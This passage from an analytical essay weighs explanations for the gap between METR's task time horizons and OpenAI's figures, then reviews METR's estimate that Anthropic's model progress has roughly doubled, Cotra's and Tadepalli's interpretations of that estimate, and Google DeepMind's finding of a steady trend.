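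The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. METR checks that its tasks are solvable, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix something that can't be fixed or find an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose 15% of delegated tasks are impossible and agents follow METR's curve with a β of 1 on the rest. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, they would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones. Their 80% horizon would then be a sixteenth of their 50% horizon on possible tasks, instead of a quarter. This would make the 80% horizon a quarter as long, while the 50% horizon would fall by only about 30%. If 20% of tasks were impossible, agents could never reach 80% on tasks of any length.

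Waiting on compute could explain only a small part of the gap. To explain the full 33-fold difference, waiting would have to make up 97% of the length of METR's tasks and none of OpenAI's estimates. This isn't plausible, because many of METR's tasks are ordinary programming with little waiting. If waiting made up half the length of METR's tasks, it would explain a factor of two. If OpenAI's estimates include waiting and METR's mostly don't, correcting for it would make the gap larger.

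Messy work is a better explanation, and Naam prefers it. In the original time horizon study, each point on METR's 16-point messiness scale lowered success by about eight percentage points. If real research tasks score five points higher than METR's, the success rate on a task that agents would otherwise complete 80% of the time falls to 40%. With a β of 1, tasks would have to be one-sixth as long to bring success back to 80%. Current models may handle messy tasks better.

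| Assumption | How many times shorter the 80% horizon becomes |
|---|---|
| Half of METR's task length is waiting, and OpenAI counts none | 2 |
| 15% of delegated tasks are impossible | 4 |
| Real tasks score five points higher for messiness | 6 |

Together these would make the horizon 48 times shorter, which is more than enough to explain the 33-fold gap. The assumptions are only illustrative, and the last two overlap, because an unclear request can be both messy and impossible. But they show that ordinary causes could explain the gap, and that waiting would probably contribute the least.

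Which tasks researchers delegate could widen or narrow the gap. An agent's success rate will rise if they hand over only what they expect it to manage, and fall if they trust it with harder tasks. Researchers may also write short, vague instructions because they plan to correct the agent as it works. If the agent needs even a sentence of help, the task doesn't count as unaided. METR's tasks come with full instructions and nobody to ask, so its horizons and OpenAI's figures measure somewhat different skills.

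### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Success on separate tasks can't show whether a company's research as a whole has sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses that question and concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR reached the estimate in the title. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March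 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable analysis choices give results between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration but calls this estimate substantially uncertain.

Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so even the full version might not settle the question.

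Unlike a time horizon, AECI growth includes time spent waiting, because it measures how much models improve over calendar time. If the pace of progress doubled entirely because researchers and agents worked faster, unavoidable waiting took up at most half of the old research cycle. Anthropic's other published measure doesn't account for waiting, because it weights tasks by human working time. By that measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. The share could reach 100% even if every training run took as long as before.

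Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster the researchers themselves must have become. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Her argument goes as follows:

1. Better models come from more training compute and better algorithms. To double overall progress through algorithms alone, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast. She uses a range of two to three times.
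2. Better algorithms need both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute stays fixed, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to become four to nine times as productive.
3. Progress uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more. She ends up at around ten times, with wide uncertainty.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is surprisingly close to the estimate of ten. But people often misjudge how much AI speeds them up, and the estimate depends on the assumed square root.

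That assumption also affects predictions of future progress. The figures in Cotra's second step would fit Amdahl's law equally well if waiting had taken up a quarter to a third of the research cycle. If labour becomes 100 times as productive, her model predicts that algorithms will improve ten times as fast, while Amdahl's law predicts less than four times. Current data on overall progress can't distinguish between the two models, because both are consistent with the doubling that METR found.

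Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.) This is the most direct evidence that waiting on compute is not a near-term limit at Anthropic. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't see whether METR looked at how long experiments take.

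Some of the acceleration may have come from shorter waits. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. Allowing for this, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In that model, doubling progress takes 3.5 times as much labour if compute stays the same, but only twice as much if compute also doubles. If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic's progress is weaker evidence of how fast research can go when compute is fixed. He thinks this favours regulation that restricts compute for research.

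### Google DeepMind's steady trend

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

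This would be expected if writing code had never been the main constraint. The constraint could instead be waiting for experiments, which would fit with extra compute having helped. But more compute can also improve a model directly, by allowing a larger training run, without shortening anyone's wait. People may also have been a bottleneck, since about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. An agent that writes a change in five minutes saves little time if the change then waits a day for review.

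Google DeepMind and METR could both be right. They studied different companies with different indexes, and Anthropic may use agents more effectively or have added more compute for experiments. The difference may also be smaller than it looks, because METR's lowest estimate, 1.1, would be hard to distinguish from a steady trend. Google DeepMind's finding may already be out of date. In an interview published by The News International on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

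If waiting on compute were a hard limit for every leading company, Anthropic's progress shouldn't have doubled without a large increase in compute or a change in how it runs experiments. Google DeepMind's steady trend is weaker evidence that waiting does limit progress, because slow reviews or poor research judgement would also produce it. To find out whether waiting held it back, Google DeepMind would need to measure how long its researchers and agents wait for results, and whether that time has changed since agents began writing most of the code.
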